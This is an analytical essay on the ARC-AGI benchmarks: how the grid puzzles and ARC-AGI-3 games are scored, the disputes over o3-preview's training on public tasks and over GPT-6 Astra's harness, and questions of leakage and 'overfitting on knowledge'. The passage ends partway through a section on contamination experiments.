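An ARC-AGI task shows the solver a few pairs of grids, typically three. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and has two attempts to produce its output. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. People see the colours, but language models usually get the grid as digits. In the invented task below, which is easier than most real ones, 0 stands for black, 2 for red, 3 for green and 6 for magenta.

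```
             Input        Output

Example 1    3 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
             0 0 6 6      0 0 3 3
             0 0 6 0      0 0 3 0
             0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0

Example 2    6 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
             0 2 0 0      0 6 0 0
             0 2 2 2      0 6 6 6

Test         2 0 0 0      ?
             0 3 3 0
             0 3 3 0
             0 0 0 0
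```

The rule is that the shape takes the colour of the top-left cell, which then turns black, so the answer is a red two-by-two square in the middle of a black grid. The second example, in which a red shape turns magenta, helps because the first alone might suggest that magenta always turns green. Every cell has to be right, so a solver who recolours the square but leaves the corner red gets no credit.

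Chollet and colleagues write that it should be impossible to prepare for any of the tasks in advance. People made each task by hand with its own rule, so memorizing the solution to one doesn't solve another. Three examples are also too few for a model to find the rule by statistics alone. The tasks require only knowledge that children have by about age four, such as what an object is and how to count small numbers, so training on millions of books should give a model little advantage.

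Language models did poorly on the test for five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, while the two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. Programs written specifically for the test did much better than these models, even though they had no general intelligence. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying out combinations of hand-written grid operations. Chollet has said that this kind of brute-force search could reach up to 50%.

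### The December 2024 test

OpenAI had ARC Prize test an unreleased version of the model, which ARC Prize later called o3-preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports results on 100 semi-private tasks at two settings that OpenAI chose. With 6 samples (separate runs) per task, o3-preview scored 75.7%. With 1,024 samples and about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%. The rules allow only two answers however many samples a system draws, so o3-preview had to choose among its own results. ARC Prize could only presume that some kind of evaluator model guided that choice.

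The cheaper run cost about $26 per task and the expensive one about $4,560, or $456,000 for all 100 tasks. ARC Prize paid people roughly $5 per task. The o3-preview costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold the model. ARC Prize has revised them twice, and it calculated the current ones by multiplying the amount of text the model generated by the price of a later product, o3-pro.

ARC Prize also ran o3-preview on 400 public evaluation tasks, which were not part of the training set but had been on the internet for years. If the model had memorised them, it should have scored much higher on them than on the semi-private tasks. It scored 82.8% at the cheaper setting and 91.5% at the expensive one, which is 7 and 4 points higher. With only 100 semi-private tasks, chance could easily produce gaps of that size, even if the two sets are equally hard. The lack of a larger gap is decent evidence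 that o3-preview was not just recalling answers.

Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough. In his account, earlier language models store millions of small programs and apply the one that best matches the prompt, so they fail when no stored program fits. He thought o3-preview could combine pieces of what it knew into a new program by searching through many possible chains of reasoning. That would explain why it used so much compute and why more compute raised its score. *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich also found the leap very impressive, but cautioned that outsiders knew too little about how the model worked.

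The test has "AGI" in its name, and people on social media soon argued over whether o3 had achieved AGI. Chollet wrote in the post that reported the scores, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet". Gary Marcus agreed in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, but complained that Chollet and an OpenAI employee had made this clear only after the live broadcast. He also pointed out that no outside scientists had examined the model.

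Chollet argued that o3-preview was not AGI mainly because it still failed some very easy tasks. Even with 1,024 samples, it missed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, roughly 34 puzzles that ARC Prize considered straightforward for people. He also expected it to score below 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would still score over 95% without training. He argued that AGI has not arrived as long as people can keep writing tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

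The post also mentions that a large combination of cheap contest programs had scored 81% on ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, a result that got much less attention. This was higher than o3-preview's score in its cheaper run, though on a different set of tasks. Nobody thinks those programs are generally intelligent. In the previous section's terms, a narrow system had a good chance of passing the test, so a pass by itself should not have changed anyone's mind much about AGI. The pass was more impressive from a general-purpose model, since the contest programs could do nothing else.

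### The dispute over the training tasks

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of them, or 300, and gave no further details. Nobody tested the same model without that training, so the training's effect on its score has not been measured directly.

Critics said that this made the comparison with earlier models unfair. OpenAI had not deliberately trained GPT-4o and the other earlier models for the test, yet charts put their scores on the same axis as o3-preview's. After watching the announcement, many people thought the new model had seen only the examples in each puzzle, as a human participant would.

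Their other objection bears more directly on AGI. People at OpenAI chose the tasks and ran the training; the model didn't notice that it was bad at grid puzzles and decide to practise. If ordinary jobs involve thousands of skills as unfamiliar to a model as grid puzzles, and developers have to train it separately for each one, then a high score after such training is little evidence of how well it would handle the skills it hasn't been trained on.

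Defenders of the result answered that a training set exists to be trained on. Chollet said the same, and added that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated artificial ARC tasks to raise the score. The 100 scored tasks were unpublished and each had its own rule, so having seen 300 others would not reveal the answers. Contest entrants had trained on little except ARC tasks for years without complaint. People also need practice, or at least a demonstration, before they can do most jobs well. OpenAI staff said that the public tasks were a tiny fraction of the training data, that the company had used the same fully general model for all its o3 evaluations, and that it had done no extra ARC-specific tuning on the final version.

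Some critics at first called this "cheating" and then withdrew the word. It was wrong, because OpenAI followed the rules and ARC Prize disclosed the training on the day of the announcement. But the comparison with contest entrants doesn't answer the fairness complaint. People knew that the contest programs were specialists, whereas they took o3-preview's score as a sign of how well a general model handles something new. The training affects how well the score shows that, even though the rules allowed it.

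How much the training matters depends on what o3-preview learned from the published tasks. ARC Prize publishes them to show the format and to teach basic concepts, such as symmetry and containment, that people already know from childhood. If the model learned only that an answer has to be a grid of digits, the training removed an irrelevant obstacle, though critics replied that a good prompt could explain the format just as well. If it learned what kinds of rules puzzle-makers tend to use, the training made the scored tasks less new to it. Chollet's formula would penalize the second effect, but the test's scoring does not.

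### What the released o3 showed

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to the public, and ARC Prize tested it again. This retest is the closest thing to a natural experiment, because OpenAI said it had not directly trained the public version on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the 100 semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. On ARC-AGI-2, which had come out a month earlier, it scored 1.9% and 2.9%.

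Marcus, in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, wrote that the failure to repeat the December result "speaks volumes". The drop from 75.7% to 53% is certainly too large to be chance. But ARC Prize lists five differences between the two versions, and only one of them is the ARC training:

- The released o3 was a different model.
- It could process images, whereas o3-preview handled only text.
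- OpenAI did not offer the public the amount of compute that o3-preview had used.
- OpenAI had trained o3-preview on ARC tasks, while the released model had probably met some indirectly, since they are on the internet.
- OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products.

Compute alone could explain much of the drop. More compute raised o3-preview's score by 12 points, and going from low to medium effort raised the released model's score by the same amount. The medium-effort run returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven as wrong. Without those seven, the score would be about 57%.

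At the high-effort setting, which used more compute, the released model answered just 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. The tasks it answered first tended to be the easy ones, so ARC Prize excluded the result from its leaderboard and warned against citing it as a score.

It is also unclear how the released model could have avoided the training. *Worse performance was due to using a worse/less adapted agency scaffold*, a forum comment, points out that developers cannot easily remove what a model has already learned. If ARC tasks were part of o3's general training data, as OpenAI staff had said, the company must either have returned to a copy saved before the model saw them or have trained the public version separately. OpenAI has not said which it did, and the comment expresses some suspicion of the claim that the released model avoided the training.

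To measure the effect of the training, OpenAI would have to train two copies of one model, one with the ARC tasks and one without, and test both with the same compute. Without that experiment, the 23-point drop is almost no evidence of how much the training helped. The 53% is more informative because a model without direct ARC training scored about ten times as high as GPT-4o, and ARC Prize noted that typical systems using a single chain of reasoning had stalled at around 30%. Direct training on the public tasks therefore cannot explain most of the jump that made o3 famous, unless OpenAI's description of the released model is wrong or the model's indirect exposure to the tasks was large.

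OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The new tasks were much harder for people too, taking a person about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the old ones. The fall in score alone therefore doesn't show that o3 had merely learned the old test.

### The rise of ARC-AGI-2 scores

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids and demonstration pairs but requires longer reasoning. A task may involve several rules applied in sequence, a rule that depends on another, or a shape used as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to work out. The table shows how quickly models improved on ARC-AGI-2.

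| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (medium effort) | 2.9% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |

The scores from July 2026 onward come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the February score comes from a compilation by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. The two from December 2025 appear in ARC Prize's yearly review (2025), which attributes much of that year's progress to "refinement loops". ARC puzzles suit this method because a system can check its guess at the rule against the demonstration pairs. It can write a short program that expresses the guess, run it on the example inputs, and revise it until the results match the example outputs.

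The startup Poetiq built software that does this around other companies' models and combines several independent runs. With Gemini 3 Pro, it raised the score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31. When an observer objected that the approach might not transfer to real work, Poetiq conceded that its ARC solver was specialised but said the larger system behind it was for general use, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*.

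Neither test distinguishes well between the best models any more. Ten entries in ARC Prize's list, all Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 models, have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%. Perhaps they all fail the same faulty or ambiguous puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, the leading models of November 2026 score between 92.5% and 95.8%, but the test has 120 tasks, so the margin of error is about four points either way.

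These scores all come from semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize has sent to the developers' servers many times, so leakage is a reasonable worry. The 2026 contest largely resolves it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks, which never leave the contest's machines. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize for a system that ran entirely offline (also reported in EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). If a system on modest hardware can score above 90% with no possible access to the items, a leak is not needed to explain a frontier model's 95%.

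Another entrant, Frieder (2026), described a system of this kind in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. Frieder started with a freely available language model with 176 billion parameters and compressed it to run on four small graphics cards. Several copies of the model work on each puzzle separately, writing and testing programs, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.2% on the contest's public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to a combination of many design and training choices. The score therefore partly reflects good engineering for grid puzzles.

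### Gemini's colour codes and "overfitting on knowledge"

While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025, ARC Prize found this in the model's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In ARC-AGI, 3 is green and 6 is magenta. But the prompt had given the model only arrays of digits, and did not mention ARC-AGI or say that the digits stood for colours.

A lucky guess is unlikely, because even a model that knew the ten colours and assigned them to the ten digits at random would get these two right only once in 90 times. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training included enough ARC data for it to recognise the test from the format alone. That seems right, but it does not show that Google trained on the test deliberately. The public tasks have been online since 2019, and an ordinary web crawl would pick up both the tasks and the colour codes. Nothing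 in the passage suggests that the model had seen any of the unpublished items.

ARC Prize thinks exposure to the public tasks is a problem even if the private ones stay secret. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, so a private test set reveals the problem. Reasoning models, however, can go a little beyond their examples. If the private tasks closely resemble the public ones, and the model has trained on very many similar puzzles, every private task will be close to something it already knows. ARC Prize calls this "overfitting on knowledge".

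The invented puzzle shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer's training data includes puzzles in which a shape takes the colour of the top-left cell, the bottom-right cell or the smallest object, or takes the most common colour. A private task in which the shape takes the colour of the nearest object would technically be new, but the model would have very little left to work out.

Producing such data is not hard. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents puzzles, solves them, has a program check the solutions, and then trains on the reasoning that worked. A developer could repeat this for millions of tasks. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with the frontier models, "either incidentally or intentionally", but says it cannot tell how much the training raised their scores.

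Some contest results support the idea that the tasks are similar enough for this to work. The winning team of 2025 relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, and it scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks. Vakde explains that every concept in those tasks also appears in the training set, although each puzzle combines the concepts into a different rule. The network had no knowledge of the world to draw on, so whatever it learned came from the puzzles.

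Some tasks can be solved without practice on other puzzles, though. CompressARC, a prize-winning entry in 2025, solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks with a tiny network that starts from random numbers and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Those tasks, at least, don't require anything that most people would call general intelligence either.

Exposure can't fully explain the frontier models' scores either. The public tasks were online for years before GPT-4o, which was presumably trained on some of them and still scored only 5%. Reasoning models then did far better on the same puzzles, and at about the same time they won gold medals in mathematics and programming contests. ARC Prize says that the new kind of overfitting is possible only because the models have become better at adapting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* calls both tests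 effectively saturated but says that saturating them took real breakthroughs.

High scores on the two tests are therefore good evidence that models got much better at working out unfamiliar rules, but weak evidence about how unfamiliar the rules can be before the models fail. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, whose interactive games were new to it. Overfitting on knowledge would explain this gap, although the games also require exploration and planning, which the grid puzzles did not test.

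ARC Prize now advises benchmark designers to make their private tasks different in kind from anything they publish. This would make it harder for a developer to prepare a model by generating more tasks like the published ones. But a model might then fail because the format is unfamiliar, and ARC Prize published the training tasks partly to avoid that problem.

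## GPT-6 Astra and the ARC-AGI-3 test

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, partly because it believed frontier models had been trained too much on puzzles like those in its first two tests. The best model scored 0.5% at launch. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and OpenAI's president was talking about an AGI era.

### Games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 task is a small video game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tells a model little more than that it is playing a game and should try to win.

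In the public game ls20, for example, the player has to make a symbol match a target and then carry it there. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. The player's energy also runs down, and each refuelling station works only once (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Schema*). A new player has to find all of this out by trying things. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

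Several parts of ARC-AGI-3's design address problems with the older tests. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one, which gave developers many examples to imitate. ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games, plus 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 private ones for ARC Prize's contest. The private games mostly use different mechanics from the public ones, so a developer who trains a model on thousands of variations of the public games should gain less. The designers also compared the games with one another and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

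After the introductory level, a player who presses buttons at random should also fail, beating a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. A more informed search did win a preview contest in August 2025, with a score of 12.58%. It used a small neural network that learned which actions changed the screen and explored as many of them as it could. To penalise this approach, ARC Prize counts every action, including exploratory ones.

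### What people scored

ARC Prize paid members of the public in San Francisco to play candidate games in 90-minute sessions. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458. About ten people tried each game once, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

This is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. It doesn't mean that a typical person can. In the data for the 25 public games, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest.

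The launch comparison, 100% for humans against under 1% for AI, used two different measures. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, and the AI figure is an efficiency score. The forum commenter momom2 called the comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its statistics to get the result. That criticism seems too harsh. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average human tester would get 48% on the public games by the efficiency score used for AI. The models of March 2026 were still far below that.

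### How the score works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the human baseline *h* by the number of actions *a* that the model took, and squares the result:

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so on a hard level it reflects only the players good enough to finish. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, it gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that doesn't finish the level gets nothing. Testers stop a run once the model has used five times the baseline on a level, which has little effect on its score, since finishing the level would then earn at most 4%.

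Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth a weight of 5/15. A model that beats the baseline on a level can earn up to 115% according to the paper's text, though the printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. The model's score for the whole game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. If it fails only the last of five levels, it can get at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it was on the others. The final score is the average over all the games.

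ARC Prize loosened these rules slightly after launch. The baseline was originally the second-best human player on each level, and the cap was 100%. ARC Prize found that one lucky human run could set an unfair baseline, and that a player who easily beat the baseline on almost every level could lose points for a single poor one. It estimated that the changes added about half a percentage point to scores.

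The new cap lets a model make up for a weak level with strong ones. In a five-level game, a model that scores 70% on the last level and 115% on the other four gets 100% for the game. ARC Prize says that a score of 100% means the AI matched or beat the median human on every level, but this model would have fallen short on the last one. The score also doesn't count anything a model does between moves, so a model can reason for any length of time before pressing a key without lowering its score.

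### From under 1% to 99.9%

The table shows some of the best scores on the semi-private games. The 1.5% figure comes from Karten's *Continual Harness*. The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's running list of results, which omits the harness each model used.

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Standard |
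| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | Not labelled |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not labelled |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% | Not labelled |

The spring models failed in ways that would look strange in a person. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning. In a painting game, Opus 4.7 noticed that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but never worked out that it should combine them to copy the picture in the corner. GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for the arcade game Breakout. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level while misunderstanding what clicking did, then kept the same wrong idea and got stuck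 on the second. The two models scored 0.18% and 0.43%.

By late July, Opus 5 had raised the record to 30.2%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning and noticed that the model had started translating the games into algebraic notation. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, suspected that something other than reasoning was limiting its model's score.

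### What the harness lets a model remember

OpenAI's models reason privately before they answer, and OpenAI found that ARC Prize's standard harness discarded this reasoning after every move. Sol had a record of its past moves and its short notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters.

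OpenAI changed two settings. The first kept Sol's private reasoning from one move to the next. The second, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it when the conversation got too long. With these changes, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways on the semi-private games. It calls the version with these features the Provider Adapter harness, because it uses whatever memory tools the model's developer provides. ARC Prize published scores and costs for each level of reasoning effort (costs here are to the nearest thousand dollars):

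| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly affects the score. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

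In the standard column, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the standard harness carries forward, while at low effort it may reason in private and lose the result. That explanation would fit OpenAI's account of the problem, but it is a guess, and each figure comes from a single run.

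At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it learned to win. It now thinks frontier models tend either to fail at a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as a person. Astra's notes were unusually compact, with lengths, coordinates and planned moves written in its own shorthand, such as "retract10 to2" for shortening one coloured mechanism.

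Astra is much less cost-efficient than the human players. Its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid them roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Which score describes Astra

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that OpenAI advertised the 99.9% score of an assembled system, although it sells a model. ARC Prize gives a better reason to prefer the lower score. The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through that interface. The instructions tell the model that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn, so a sufficiently intelligent model should be able to write down whatever it will need later, as a person with a failing memory would in a notebook. Astra took excellent notes in the standard harness but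 still lost more than a third of the points.

The first argument for the higher score is that the people in the baseline remembered their thoughts between moves. A model that loses its private reasoning after every key press has a handicap that those people didn't have and that OpenAI's customers don't normally impose. The two settings are standard in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and any developer who pays for the API can turn them on. The settings contain no hints about the games.

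In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet makes a similar distinction. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to all API users. He concedes that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but thinks this is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

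Astra's 99.9% with the adapter describes its ability better than its 62.7% with the standard harness, because a harness that only preserves a model's memories doesn't play the game for it. But the lower score is the right one for comparisons with earlier models. In its launch table, OpenAI wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. A footnote mentions that Astra ran with two changed settings, but readers would have to know already that Sol ran without them. With the standard harness, the increase from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is still a very large improvement in under two months.

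The older models could already do well on the public games when they used harnesses made for this kind of game. Zeng and colleagues built one in which the model writes its theory of the game as a program, checks the program against every move so far, and plans by running it. With this harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding tool. Sol scored 96.7% with the harness. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) reports a similar result from a simpler setup, in which the model had only to keep a description of the game in words, though it could also run code. At maximum effort, Sol finished every public level in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

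Rodionov warns that Sol came out after the public games, so the result shows only that the public set is saturated. Special harnesses can also fail on games their makers haven't seen. In ARC Prize's early tests, one raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Even so, these results suggest that Astra's jump in September was less sudden than it looks on the leaderboard. Part of what changed was the official test, which now let the model remember what it was doing.

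### Revised figures and later models

The Next Web, citing *Fortune*, reports that archived copies of OpenAI's launch post show changes to five metrics on launch day. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% and ended at 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have a few points of noise. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, used the word "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought the changes were more ordinary, since scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, but he wanted companies to say what they had changed.

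The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.9%. Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably just switched to reporting the higher-scoring setting. The 1.3-point difference is too small to matter.

By late November the test could no longer distinguish between the leading models. GPT-6.2 had scored 100%, and models from Google and Anthropic had passed 97%. Some weaker models still scored near the bottom, including ones that did well on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

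### The AGI claims and the replies

Greg Brockman made a stronger claim in an interview than he had at the press briefing. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there," in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He added that people may look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra. Jensen Huang also said that "AGI has arrived."

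ARC Prize praised the model but did not call it AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in a quotation for OpenAI's launch post that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize's own post calls the result a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", explaining that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world mostly doesn't. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

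ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI, as its definition of AGI implies. A sceptical reader might still suspect it of changing its standard, because Astra outperformed the median human in the human data ARC Prize had published earlier in the year. When it published that data, ARC Prize wrote that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human", and presented the data as evidence that AGI had not arrived. Its mistake was to advertise the test in language that encouraged people to treat a pass as proof of AGI.

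The score is even weaker evidence of AGI under OpenAI's own definition, which is about economically valuable work, because playing coloured grid games is rarely paid work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the tests of professional work in OpenAI's launch post.

Gary Marcus was more favorable to Astra than his record would suggest. In his "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called the model "pretty impressive" and noted that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance. He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds them. gleem summarizes him as still needing to see more. According to the AGI Society, Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten varied tasks he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two would take success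 on eight of them as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

The AGI Society tried to settle the matter by comparing Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed over the decades, including Turing's imitation game, the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the Employment Test, in which it has to do the jobs people are paid for. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can create something its designers can't account for, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It concluded that nobody had directly tested Astra on several of the proposed dimensions. Brockman and Huang may be right under some definition, but the public evidence didn't establish that.

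### Whether Astra practised for the games

Astra could easily have seen the public games. Three of them had been online since July 2025 and the rest since March 2026. ARC Prize had also published 342 recordings of people playing them, along with software that scores 100% by replaying human solutions. For this reason, ARC Prize never lists scores from the public games on its official leaderboard.

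OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games, but outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check. OpenAI says in a footnote that the two changed settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this statement covers only the harness, not the training. The evidence for such training is circumstantial. ARC Prize believes that something similar happened with its first two tests. According to a comment in the intenex thread on Hacker News, Chollet guessed when asked that ARC-AGI-3 would last about a year, depending on how much developers "explicitly targeted" it. It lasted six months, which could mean that developers targeted it or that models improved faster than he expected.

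A model cannot have learned the solutions to the semi-private games from the web, because the games are unpublished. Faisal writes that this hidden set makes memorisation impossible, but the games could still leak through testing. ARC Prize had to send them to OpenAI's servers twelve times to test Astra in two harnesses at six effort settings, and it had sent them to several companies before that. ARC Prize has not reported any breach of its no-retention agreements.

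Astra's weaker results are some evidence against a leak. If the model had memorized the solutions beforehand, it shouldn't have needed to retain its reasoning from one move to the next, and it should have done well in either harness. Instead it scored 17.5% at low effort in the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. This suggests that it worked out the games as it played and did badly when its earlier reasoning was discarded.

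ARC Prize usually checks for leaks by comparing a model's public and semi-private scores, but this is less helpful here because its documents conflict about which games are harder. ARC Prize says in the April paper that the semi-private games are much harder, but in its testing policy that the public ones are. Sol's standard scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper better. The comparison also can't reveal a leak when a model scores close to 100% on both sets, because there is almost no gap between the scores.

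Keeping the scored games secret cannot rule out training on similar ones. A developer could generate practice games in the same way as practice grid puzzles. The scored games would still be new, but the model would have practiced extensively at working out what the keys do, looking for a goal, and keeping notes. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and says that its leaderboard should discount it "to the extent possible", though little such discounting is possible for a commercial model.

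Action counts might help show whether Astra's training included the same mechanics as the test games. For each game, ARC Prize estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the rules. The difference between that number and a good first attempt is roughly the number of actions spent exploring. A model trained on the same mechanics would explore less, so comparing Astra's counts with these minimums would be more informative than comparing them with the median human's. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because a very good reasoner also needs fewer experiments.

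The best available evidence comes from DiG-bench, a different set of games that another group of researchers published in August 2026. It also hides the rules and the goal, but its games use short strings of letters, numbers and symbols instead of coloured grids. It appeared only weeks before Astra, so OpenAI had little time to train for it. Zeng and colleagues report that Astra, with a basic harness, won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort and 11 at medium effort. Practice on coloured grids alone is unlikely to explain the 19 wins, so Astra probably has a fairly broad ability to discover hidden rules, at least in small games that give clear feedback.

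## Experiments that put test questions into training data

To measure how much leaked test questions raise a model's score, researchers train models with and without the questions and compare the results. Finding the questions in a model's training data does not show the size of this effect.

### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose a fraction *f* of a test's items leaked. The model answers a share *p* of the clean items correctly and a share *q* of the leaked ones. Its score is then:

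score = (1 − *f*) × *p* + *f* × *q*

If a model solves *p* = 60% of the clean items and *q* = 95% of the leaked ones, and *f* = 20% of the items leaked, its score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%, which is seven points higher than without the leak. In general, a leak adds *f* × (*q* − *p*), so the same leak helps a weak model more than a strong one. If the model could solve only 10% of the clean items, the leak would add 17 points. If it could solve 90% of them, the leak would add at most two.

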